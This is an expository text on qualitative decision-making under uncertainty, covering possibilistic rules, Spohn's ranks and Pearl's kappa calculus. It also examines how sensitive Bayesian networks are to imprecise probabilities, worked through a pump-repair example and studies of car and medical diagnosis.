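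Dubois and colleagues derive the common scale from Savage's first postulate. A sure outcome and a bet on an event are both acts, so anyone who can rank all acts can rank outcomes against bets. However, people can seldom rank all acts. The main argument for assuming a common scale is that doing without one has worked badly. *Decision, nonmonotonic reasoning and possibilistic logic*, a survey by researchers who tried both approaches, concludes that the approach without a common scale is ineffective for practical decisions.

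### Ties between unequal acts

Suppose the supplier of the new pump offers a refund if the old one turns out to have been sound. Replacing the pump on these terms has outcomes of 4, 2 and 2. This is never worse than the original Replace and is two levels better in the most plausible state. Yet both have a cautious score of 2, because the score comes from the outcome for a worn pump, which the refund doesn't change.

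The optimistic rule can be worse. An act with outcomes of 4, 0 and 0 leads to a breakdown unless the pump is sound, but it ties with an act that brings the best outcome in every state. One plausible good or bad outcome hides all the others, which Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues call the drowning effect in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (2019).

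The company could use the cautious rule first and break ties with the optimistic one. This would favour the offer with the refund, but it wouldn't break every tie. A better repair that raised the outcome for a failing pump from 1 to 3 would still tie with the ordinary repair under both rules.

The ties also violate the sure-thing principle. The refund offer and the original Replace have the same outcome if the pump is worn. If that shared outcome rises from 2 to 4, the cautious score becomes 3 for the refund offer and 2 for Replace, so the company now prefers the refund offer, although only the shared outcome has changed.

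Part of the problem is the small number of scores. Weng's formula gives 2,101 ways to assign possibilities to five outcomes on a five-level scale, but the cautious rule has only five scores. Giang and Shenoy's pairs distinguish nine classes, and using the cautious rule and then the optimistic one distinguishes at most 25. More levels would generally help, but the refund offer and the original Replace would tie however finely the scale was divided.

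Ben Amor and colleagues measured how often such ties matter in plans with several steps. They generated random decision trees with two to seven successive decisions, using ten levels, and compared the simple rules with refined versions that break ties. A simple rule's plan was also the best under the refined version in at most 82 per cent of cases, and less often as the trees got longer.

### Back to expected utility

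Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (published in full in 2005), asked whether a qualitative rule could avoid these ties by satisfying strict Pareto dominance, which ranks one act above another if it is better in some possible state and worse in none. They found that it could, but that rules repaired in this way are special forms of expected utility.

The repaired cautious rule keeps both numbers for each state, the implausibility and the utility, and writes the larger one first. For Replace, this gives the pairs (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and the refund changes the first pair to (4, 0). The rule compares pairs by their first number and uses the second to break ties. To compare two acts, it compares their worst pairs, then their next worst if these are equal, and so on. The worst pair is (2, 0) without the refund and (2, 1) with it, so the refund offer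 ranks higher. Among the original three acts, the worst pairs are (3, 0) for Repair, (2, 1) for Wait and (2, 0) for Replace, so the rule ranks them in that order, as the expert's probabilities and the manager's utilities did in the first section.

The analyst can get the same order from expected utility by giving each level a number so much larger than the next one down that lower levels can never outweigh it. For the pump, levels 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 could become 1, 0.1, 0.001, 0.0000001 and 0. Rescaled to add up to 1, the numbers for the three possibilities give probabilities of about 0.91 for sound, 0.09 for worn and 0.00000009 for failing. The same scale gives each outcome a loss, based on how many levels it is below the best. A breakdown is four levels below, so its loss is 1, and an outcome at level 2 is two levels below, so its loss is 0.001. The expected losses are about 0.0000001 for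 Repair, 0.00009 for Wait and 0.001 for Replace.

Any numbers that fall steeply enough produce the same order, so nobody has to choose specific ones, and Fargier and Sabbadin still regard the method as qualitative. But a company that follows the repaired rule acts as if the chance of a failing pump were about one in eleven million, although its expert put it at one in five. The rule implies big-stepped probabilities, like those the likely dominance rule needed.

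Calculating with such numbers can also introduce rounding errors. Ben Amor and colleagues replaced the step-by-step comparison with an ordinary expected utility calculation, which is equivalent in theory. But the computer had to round extremely small numbers, and fewer than 80 per cent of the resulting plans were the best under the refined rule.

### Probabilities as powers of a small number

Possibility levels have an order but no fixed distances between them. A related method, the kappa calculus, gives the distances a meaning by recording each probability only as a power of a small number. If that number is 0.1, rank 0 covers probabilities from 0.1 to 1, rank 1 covers 0.01 to 0.1, and so on.

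The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn invented these ranks to represent plain belief, such as believing that the pump isn't failing. Rank 0 means no disbelief, higher ranks mean firmer disbelief, and a person believes something if its opposite has a rank above 0. In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (Spohn, 2013), which first appeared in 1990, he argues that probability has no equivalent of plain belief. A probability of 1 doesn't work because no later evidence can lower it, and people do change their minds. A threshold such as 0.95 doesn't work either, because someone who believes two things normally believes them both together, but each can have a probability above 0.95 while the combination is below it.

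Ranks combine in three ways:

- The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks.
- The rank of "A and B" is the rank of A plus the rank of B given A.
- The rank of A given B is the rank of "A and B" minus the rank of B.

These rules follow the ordinary laws of probability. Adding 0.1 and 0.001 gives a number close to 0.1, so the larger probability, which has the lower rank, determines the result. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.001 gives 0.0001, so the powers add. Spohn also derives a version of Bayes' theorem. Suppose the expert starts with ranks of 0, 1 and 2 for the three states, and the pump then vibrates heavily.

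| | Sound | Worn | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank before | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of heavy vibration in this state | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank after (sum minus the lowest sum) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

She now believes that the pump isn't sound, but has no view on whether it is worn or failing. If each rank stood for exactly that power of 0.1, Bayes' theorem would give probabilities of about 0.05 for sound and 0.48 each for worn and failing, which matches her beliefs.

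The evidence can also be uncertain. Suppose, instead of observing vibration, she hears from a colleague that the pump isn't sound, and she accepts this with a firmness of 1. Worn moves to rank 0 and failing to rank 1, keeping the gap between them, and sound moves to rank 1. If she had seen the damage herself, she might accept that the pump isn't sound with a firmness of 3, which would put sound at rank 3. Spohn deliberately sets no highest rank, so later evidence can always restore a state she has disbelieved.

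Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, a paper from 1992, suggest words for the ranks. If an event has rank 1, a person believes that it won't happen. At rank 2 she believes this strongly, and at rank 3 very strongly. They also point out a drawback of the system, that many small probabilities never add up to a large one. For example, if each of 20 independent parts has a 0.05 probability of failing, each failure has rank 1, and so does "at least one part fails". An engineer using these ranks would believe that no part will fail, although the probability that at least one does is 0.64. This is a form of the lottery paradox, in which someone believes that each ticket will lose, and so that they all will, although one has to win.

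Ranks are also hard to combine with data. Spohn thinks experts may find it easier to give ranks than probabilities, but he doesn't see how to use statistics with ranks. A company with records of twelve dismantled pumps would therefore need another way to convert the records into ranks.

### Decisions with orders of magnitude

In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl extended ranks to utilities in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2013). He writes each outcome's utility as a power of the same small number. In his theory, a person ought to do something if doing it has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. Suppose a breakdown that floods a hospital is two orders of magnitude worse than a wasted repair. If "failing" has rank 1, the expected loss from waiting is one order of magnitude larger than the cost of a wasted repair, so the company should repair.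 The cautious rule can't represent this reasoning, because a state with possibility 1 can't lower any act's score below 3, however bad the outcome.

If "failing" has rank 2, the two losses are of the same order and the method gives no answer. *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (2013) argues that Pearl's utility scale is too coarse, so its conclusions are sometimes weaker than necessary. With the finer scale the paper proposes, the method ranks one option above another exactly when every set of numbers that fits the orders of magnitude would. Some information is still lost, because quantities of this kind cannot grow through addition, as *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (2013) notes, so ten losses of the same order count as one. Fargier and Sabbadin show that order-of-magnitude utilities also violate strict Pareto dominance.

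Ranks don't help with the original pump, because the expert's probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 are all above 0.1, which gives all three states rank 0. The method is meant for problems where the probabilities span several orders of magnitude, such as finding a rare fault in a machine.

### The car that wouldn't start

In 1994, Henrion, Provan and colleagues tested ranks on a problem of this kind (*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, 2013). They used a Bayesian network to diagnose why a car won't start. The network had nine named faults, such as a bad battery or an empty tank, and three more that covered all other causes. The mechanic could observe up to ten findings, including those from the fuel gauge and the spark plugs.

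The researchers built 116 test cases from the twelve faults. For each fault, they set every finding to its most likely value, then removed the findings one at a time, starting with the most expensive to check. Four of the faults were also findings, so the researchers left each of these out of the cases for that fault. They ran every case with the full probabilities and again after converting the probabilities to ranks. They scored each method by the probability it gave to the true fault. For ranks, they divided the probability equally among the faults with the lowest rank and gave the others zero.

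With the original network, the two methods did about equally well. As the number of findings rose from one to ten, the average probability of the true fault rose from about 0.15 to about 0.47, and the average number of faults sharing the lowest rank fell from seven to 1.2. Even the full probabilities did no better than 0.47, because some of the faults were indistinguishable in the network.

The faults in this network were very rare, so the researchers multiplied their prior odds by up to 1,000, giving six sets of priors.

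| Prior odds multiplied by | Average prior | Highest prior | Ranks compared with full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | About as good |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.010 | About as good |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.048 | About as good |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.091 | About as good |
| 300 | 0.089 | 0.231 | Much worse |
| 1,000 | 0.214 | 0.500 | Much worse |

The column of highest priors may explain the sudden drop. The researchers used 0.1 as the small number, after finding that smaller values did slightly worse. In the first four sets, every fault has a prior below 0.1 and so starts at rank 1 or higher. In the last two, some faults have priors above 0.1, so they start at rank 0, and the method treats them as fully believable before the mechanic has checked anything.

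Henrion and colleagues conclude that ranks may work well for most machines, and for some medical problems if each disease has a prior below 1 per cent. They warn that they tested only one small network, with few loops and short chains of causes. The cases also came from the network itself instead of from real cars, so every fault produced its most typical symptoms. And the researchers calculated the ranks from probabilities they already had. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy is lost in rounding good probabilities, but not whether experts can supply good ranks, which is the main reason for using them. (The next section covers what happens when the probabilities contain random errors instead.)

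A companion study from the same year, *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013), also used a network for car faults. It compared how ranks and probabilities ordered six faults under eight combinations of symptoms. With 0.2 as the small number, the orders agreed in all eight cases, apart from ties in rank. With 0.02, the two likeliest faults changed places in three cases. The methods differed more in how strongly they supported a conclusion. With 0.02, in four of the eight cases, the ranks led to the belief that the fuel pump was bad, whereas the probabilities left the question open.

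They traced the differences to two patterns in the network. One is a chain, in which each event makes the next one likely. Suppose each event has a probability of 0.8 if the one before it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. If the first event has happened, the second has a probability of 0.8 and the third 0.68, and after ten links the probability has fallen almost to 0.5. With ranks, the belief is just as firm after ten links as after one.

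The other pattern is a fork, in which one cause has several effects. Suppose the cause has a prior of 0.04, and each effect has a probability of 0.8 with the cause and 0.2 without it. As the mechanic observes one, two, three and then four effects, the probability of the next effect rises gradually, from 0.29 to 0.44, 0.64 and 0.75. With 0.2 as the small number, the ranks give disbelief in the next effect after one effect, no opinion after two and belief after three, and further effects don't strengthen that belief.

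Darwiche and Goldszmidt expected the similar orders to lead to similar recommendations for repair, but neither study included utilities. A mechanic who always checks the most likely fault first needs only the order. If that check is expensive and the next one is cheap, he also needs to know how much more likely the first fault is.

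## How precise the numbers must be

Experts often can't tell whether a probability should be 0.20 or 0.25. How much this matters depends on how much an error in a model's inputs changes its answer. Researchers have tested this by deliberately making the numbers in working Bayesian networks less accurate, and their conclusions depend a good deal on how they measured the effect.

### The 1996 noise experiments

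The best-known test found that even large errors in the probabilities did little harm. In their 1996 paper *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) used three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They took all three from a larger network, which they also used to generate artificial patients. Each patient's findings arrived in five stages, from the first complaints to biopsies.

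Adding noise directly to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1, so the researchers added it to the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, and the log-odds here are the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.44. Subtracting 0.5 instead lowers it from 0.20 to 0.07. The experiments used much more noise, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3.

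| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.20 after one standard deviation down | 0.20 after one standard deviation up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.996 |

The researchers added noise separately to the probabilities that a disease causes a finding, the probabilities of findings from unlisted causes, and the prior probabilities of the diseases. They made ten noisy versions of each of the three original networks for each type of probability and level of noise. Including the originals, they had 273 networks, which they ran 291,200 times in total. The average probability that the networks assigned to the truth fell only modestly. It fell most when the noise was in the probabilities that a disease causes a finding.

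That noise mainly made the networks miss diseases that were present. Suppose a disease causes fever with probability 0.5, and 5 per cent of people without the disease have a fever from other causes. By the noisy-OR formula, fever is then 10.5 times as likely with the disease as without it. If noise changes the 0.5 to 0.1 in one version of the network and to 0.9 in another, the ratio becomes 2.9 in the first and 18.1 in the second. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio, so the relevant average is the geometric mean, 7.2. This is lower than 10.5, so on average noise in the links weakens the evidence for a disease.

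### What the average hides

The average probability given to the truth is a linear score, so it rewards extreme answers. If 70 per cent of patients with certain findings have a disease, a network that gives each such patient a probability of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average (the paper misprints this as 0.56), while one that gives each a probability of 1 scores 0.70.

Henrion and colleagues use a similar example to argue that symmetric noise doesn't matter. A network that randomly gives half of these patients a probability of 1 and the other half 0.4 also scores 0.58. But if doctors treat everyone whose probability is above 0.5, they will treat all the patients with the accurate network and only half with the noisy one. Each untreated patient still has a 70 per cent chance of having the disease. The networks do differ in Brier score, with an average loss of 0.21 for the accurate network and 0.30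 for the noisy one.

The paper acknowledges that its linear score can improve when a noisy network disagrees with the original. It also warns that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested three networks that diagnose faults in aeroplane systems and found that some were more sensitive than people had believed. They recommend checking whether the order of the most probable causes changes, instead of averaging the probability of the true cause.

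### Counting correct diagnoses

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) counted how often a network's most probable diagnosis was correct after they added noise to its probabilities. They used eight medical models and real patient records. The largest, Hepar II, has 70 variables and covers 11 liver diseases, with records from 699 patients. For each patient, they estimated the probabilities from all the other patients' records before adding noise.

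They first tried the 1996 measure on Hepar II. The average probability of the true disease rose as they added noise, probably because noise tends to raise the diseases' small prior probabilities. But the ranking of the diseases was changing for individual patients. By the count of correct diagnoses, all eight models got worse with noise, though the loss was minimal up to a standard deviation of about 0.2. That figure comes mainly from Hepar II, which they had tested in steps of 0.1 in earlier work, whereas the tests on all eight models used steps of 0.5.

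Noise of 0.2 can still change the decision about the pump. An upward error of one standard deviation raises the expert's probability for "sound" from 0.45 to 0.56. If the probabilities for "worn" and "failing" shrink in proportion, the test sum falls from 2.4 to 1.9 and the company should wait.

Oniśko and Druzdzel also imitated biased experts. In each row of a table, they moved some probability from the smallest entry to the largest to imitate overconfidence, and from the largest to the smallest to imitate underconfidence. Overconfidence did the least harm in all eight models and underconfidence did the most, with unbiased noise in between.

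This result may partly reflect how they created the bias. With a shift of 0.5, the pump expert's probabilities become 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07 in the overconfident version, and 0.21, 0.35 and 0.44 in the underconfident version. The underconfident shift moves nearly twice as much probability and makes "failing" the most likely state, whereas the overconfident shift can never change which state is most likely. A count of correct diagnoses would therefore show no harm from overconfidence here. But overconfidence lowers the test sum to 1.77, so the company would wait when it should repair.

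### Rounding

Rounding to a fine scale changes each number only slightly, so it is a milder test than adding noise, but rounding to a coarse scale can change some numbers a lot. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Oniśko and Druzdzel rounded all 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II to increasingly coarse scales. A ten-step scale, for example, allows only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

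| Steps between 0 and 1 | Correct diagnoses, plain rounding | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 56.9% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Plain rounding to tenths halved the number of correct diagnoses because it turned 19 per cent of the probabilities into zeros, which no evidence can raise. When the researchers replaced each zero with a small number such as 0.001, nearly all the loss disappeared, and the size of the replacement made little difference. Even when they rounded with a single step, so that every probability was close to 0 or 1, the network kept about four fifths of its correct diagnoses. The three other models they tested behaved similarly, and Oniśko and Druzdzel reached the same conclusion in a longer 2013 study of rounding. Tschiatschek and colleagues,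 in *Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters*, found that storing the probabilities with far fewer digits did not significantly reduce the number of correct classifications.

Forecasters lose more from rounding. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

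These findings are compatible because the tests used the numbers differently. A diagnostic network combines many probabilities, and the researchers checked only which disease ranked first, so small errors often cancelled out or left the order unchanged. In the tournament, the forecast itself was the answer, so rounding discarded part of what the forecaster knew. A decision model falls between the two. As in diagnosis, the chosen act stays the same over a range of probabilities, but the utilities determine where that range ends.

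### Finding the numbers that matter

Unlike an average over a whole network, one-way sensitivity analysis shows which numbers need care. It involves changing one probability at a time and recalculating the answer. If the row contains several other probabilities, analysts usually scale them so that they keep their proportions and the row still adds up to 1.

If x is the probability being changed, the probability of the answer is (ax + b)/(cx + d). The numerator is the probability of the answer and the evidence together, and the denominator is the probability of the evidence. Both are straight-line functions of x. A computer needs only a few calculations to find the constants.

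*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011), a paper from 2002, includes an example with a small network about a fire alarm. Someone has seen smoke, but nobody has reported people leaving the building. If x is the probability of smoke when there is no fire, the probability of a fire given this evidence is 0.003165/(0.9684x + 0.003165). With the original x of 0.01, this is about 0.25. Lowering x to about 0.003 doubles the probability of a fire, so whoever supplies x has to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 300.

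The slope of the curve at the current value can mislead. In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, a 2001 paper, Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013) applied the method to the oesophageal cancer network. One of the network's probabilities was 0.07. The slope there was only 0.53, so a change of 0.01 would move the answer by about 0.005, but at 0.02 the slope was 4.74. An analyst who looked only at the slope at 0.07 would have thought this number fairly safe, although a small error downward could change the answer a great deal.

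For decisions, it is more useful to know how far a number can move before the preferred answer changes. Van der Gaag and Renooij call this its admissible deviation. In one patient's case, a probability of 0.02 had a steep slope, but the most likely stage of the cancer stayed the same until that probability reached 0.17. In another, a probability of 0.05 had to fall by only 0.002 to change the most likely stage, and no specialist could estimate a number that accurately. Of the network's 932 probabilities, 206 could affect the stage before any patient data were entered, and as many as 826 could for a particular patient. The analyst therefore has to repeat the analysis for many typical patients, although *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) offers limits that hold whatever the evidence.

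The table applies the same idea to the pump, scaling the other two probabilities in proportion.

| State | Expert's probability | Repair is best from | to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.45 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Worn | 0.35 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Failing | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The expert's probability for "sound" is closest to a limit, so the analyst should check it first. The limit depends partly on where the extra probability comes from. The probability for "sound" can rise by 0.10 if the increase comes entirely from "worn", but by only 0.08 if it comes entirely from "failing".

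### How far one number can move an answer

Chan and Darwiche prove a limit that holds for every Bayesian network, so the analyst can use it without running the network. If an input has only two possible values, changing its probability can't change the odds of any answer by a larger factor than it changes the input's own odds. In symbols, if O(x) and O(y) are the odds of the input and the answer before the change, and O′(x) and O′(y) are the odds after it, then

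|ln O′(y) − ln O(y)| ≤ |ln O′(x) − ln O(x)|.

The proof starts from Chan and Darwiche's result that, if the input has probability x and the answer has probability y, the slope of y against x is never steeper than y(1 − y)/[x(1 − x)]. The log-odds of a probability p change at a rate of 1/[p(1 − p)] as p changes, so the answer's log-odds never move faster than the input's. Adding up many small steps gives the limit for a change of any size.

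In another version of the alarm example, people are reported leaving the building but there is no smoke. The network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this to 0.65. This small absolute change multiplies the prior odds of tampering by just under 1.9, and the answer's odds rise by the same factor. The limit also applies to every other answer in the network. The probability of a fire, which was 0.029, must stay between 0.016 and 0.053 after this change, and the exact calculation gives 0.021.

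The limit shows which numbers need the most care. The next table gives the range an input must stay within to guarantee that the answer changes by no more than 0.05.

| Input now | Safe range if the answer is 0.9 | Safe range if the answer is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0.016 to 0.024 |

Inputs near 0 or 1 therefore need the most accuracy, and answers near 0 or 1 are the most stable. Chan and Darwiche think this explains some of the robustness in the 1996 experiments, where many of the answers were above 0.9. The worst combination is an extreme input and a middling answer. Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999. If we learn that either both happened or neither did, each possibility has a probability of 0.5. If we had rounded the 0.001 down to 0, we would be certain that neither happened.

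Chan and Darwiche extend the limit to inputs with more than two values. The analyst divides each new probability by the old one, then divides the largest ratio by the smallest. Replacing the pump expert's 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 with her colleague's 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 gives ratios of 1.44, 0.71 and 0.50. So if the pump's condition were one variable in a larger network, switching between the experts' numbers could change the odds of any conclusion by a factor of at most 2.9. A conclusion with a probability of 0.5 would stay between 0.26 and 0.74.

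This guarantee covers only one row of one table. If ten rows each have odds that are wrong by a factor of 1.2, the answer's odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Changing one number at a time can't reveal such combined effects. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, therefore recommend also drawing all the probabilities at random from plausible ranges, many times, and looking at the spread of answers. The spread shows whether the combined errors matter, but it doesn't identify the numbers responsible, so the analyst needs both methods.

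### When to stop asking

Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, turn these checks into a procedure for interviewing experts. The experts first give a quick estimate and a wide plausible range for every probability. The analyst finds the numbers whose ranges most affect the answer, then returns to the experts or the literature to refine only those numbers. The analyst repeats this until the model performs satisfactorily, further accuracy is not worth the effort, or no one knows enough to improve the estimates.

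An input's plausible range matters as much as its slope, which is how much the answer changes per unit change in the input. In an invented medical example, the answer is the probability that a cancer patient will fall into a coma. If the cancer has spread, the probability of a brain tumour is 0.2, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.5, and the probability of raised calcium is 0.8, with a range of 0.75 to 0.85. Varying each from 0 to 1, the calcium figure changes the answer four times as much as the tumour figure. Within their plausible ranges, however, the tumour figure changes it slightly more (0.014 against 0.012). The probability of raised calcium in patients whose cancer hasn't spread changes the answer far more than either, by about 0.086, so the analyst should refine that one first.

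Experts' time may be better spent on a network's graph than on its numbers. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) removed variables from medical networks and re-estimated the probabilities each time. One network interpreted recordings of babies' heartbeats before birth, and they scored how well it distinguished normal cases from the rest (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance). Removing the most informative fifth of the variables lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing two fifths lowered it to 0.64. Most of the models tolerated a few such errors, but Oniśko and Druzdzel advise builders to put the graph before the precision of the numbers.

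To decide whether more accuracy is worth its cost, the company can calculate the value of information. This is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus the expected utility of choosing now. If the company could learn the pump's exact condition, it would leave a sound pump alone, repair a worn one and replace a failing one. With the expert's probabilities, the expected utility would be 0.45 × 100 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.20 × 60 = 85, compared with 70 for repairing now. Perfect knowledge is worth the difference of 15 points, which is the most that any inspection could be worth.

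A real inspection is worth less than a perfect one. Suppose a test finds heavy vibration in 10 per cent of sound pumps, 40 per cent of worn ones and 90 per cent of failing ones. The best policy is then to replace the pump if the test finds heavy vibration and wait if the result is normal. Testing and following this policy has an expected utility of 75, so the test is worth 5 points. If it costs the equivalent of 6 points, the company should skip it and repair the pump.

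The company can set an upper limit on the value of an inspection without knowing how likely each state of the pump is. Suppose it chose at random, waiting with probability 0.4 and replacing with probability 0.6. Its expected utility would be 76 if the pump were sound, 60 if it were worn and 36 if it were failing. Each figure is at most 24 points below the utility of the best act for that state, so perfect knowledge of the state can't be worth more than 24 points.

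Asking the expert more questions also has value, but only because her answers might change the decision. Waiting scores 10 × (2 − the test sum) points more than repairing. Suppose the company thinks another interview is equally likely to move the sum from 2.4 to 1.5 or to 3.3, and Repair would still be the best act at 3.3. At 1.5, switching to Wait would gain 5 points, so the interview is worth half that, 2.5 points. If the sum could only move to 2.1 or 2.7, the interview would be worth nothing, because the company would repair either way. Errors near the threshold of 2 also do little harm. If the true sum is 1.9, a company that repairs the pump loses only 1 point by not waiting.

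### Rare disasters

These calculations are least reliable when the decision depends on something very unlikely and very bad. Suppose another pump has a 0.20 probability of being worn and is otherwise almost certainly sound. Its failure would flood a hospital, with a utility of −2,000 instead of 0. Wait is better than Repair only if the probability of failure is below about 0.006, or 1 in 170. Wait is about 2 points better at a probability of 0.005 and 29 points worse at 0.02.

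The evidence that rough numbers are good enough hardly applies to this pump. Rounding to tenths, or even to hundredths, would lose the difference that matters, and an assessor could hardly mark such a small difference on a line. Counting correct diagnoses wouldn't reveal the problem. Oniśko and Druzdzel give the example of a cancer that affects one person in a million. A model that always gives the answer "no cancer" is right 99.9999 per cent of the time and never finds a case. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved forecasts especially for very rare events. Data may not help much, because to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below the threshold, the company would have to open about 510 similar pumps and find none failing.

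The calculated value of information can be badly wrong in such a case, because it depends on the probability in doubt. If the expert says that the pump can't be failing, perfect knowledge of its condition seems to be worth only 4 points, so the company would turn down an inspection that costs 5. If the true probability of failing is 0.02, the same knowledge is worth 16 points to a company that knows that probability, and more to one that would otherwise have waited. Before it stops asking, the company should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest probability of disaster that the expert can't rule out.
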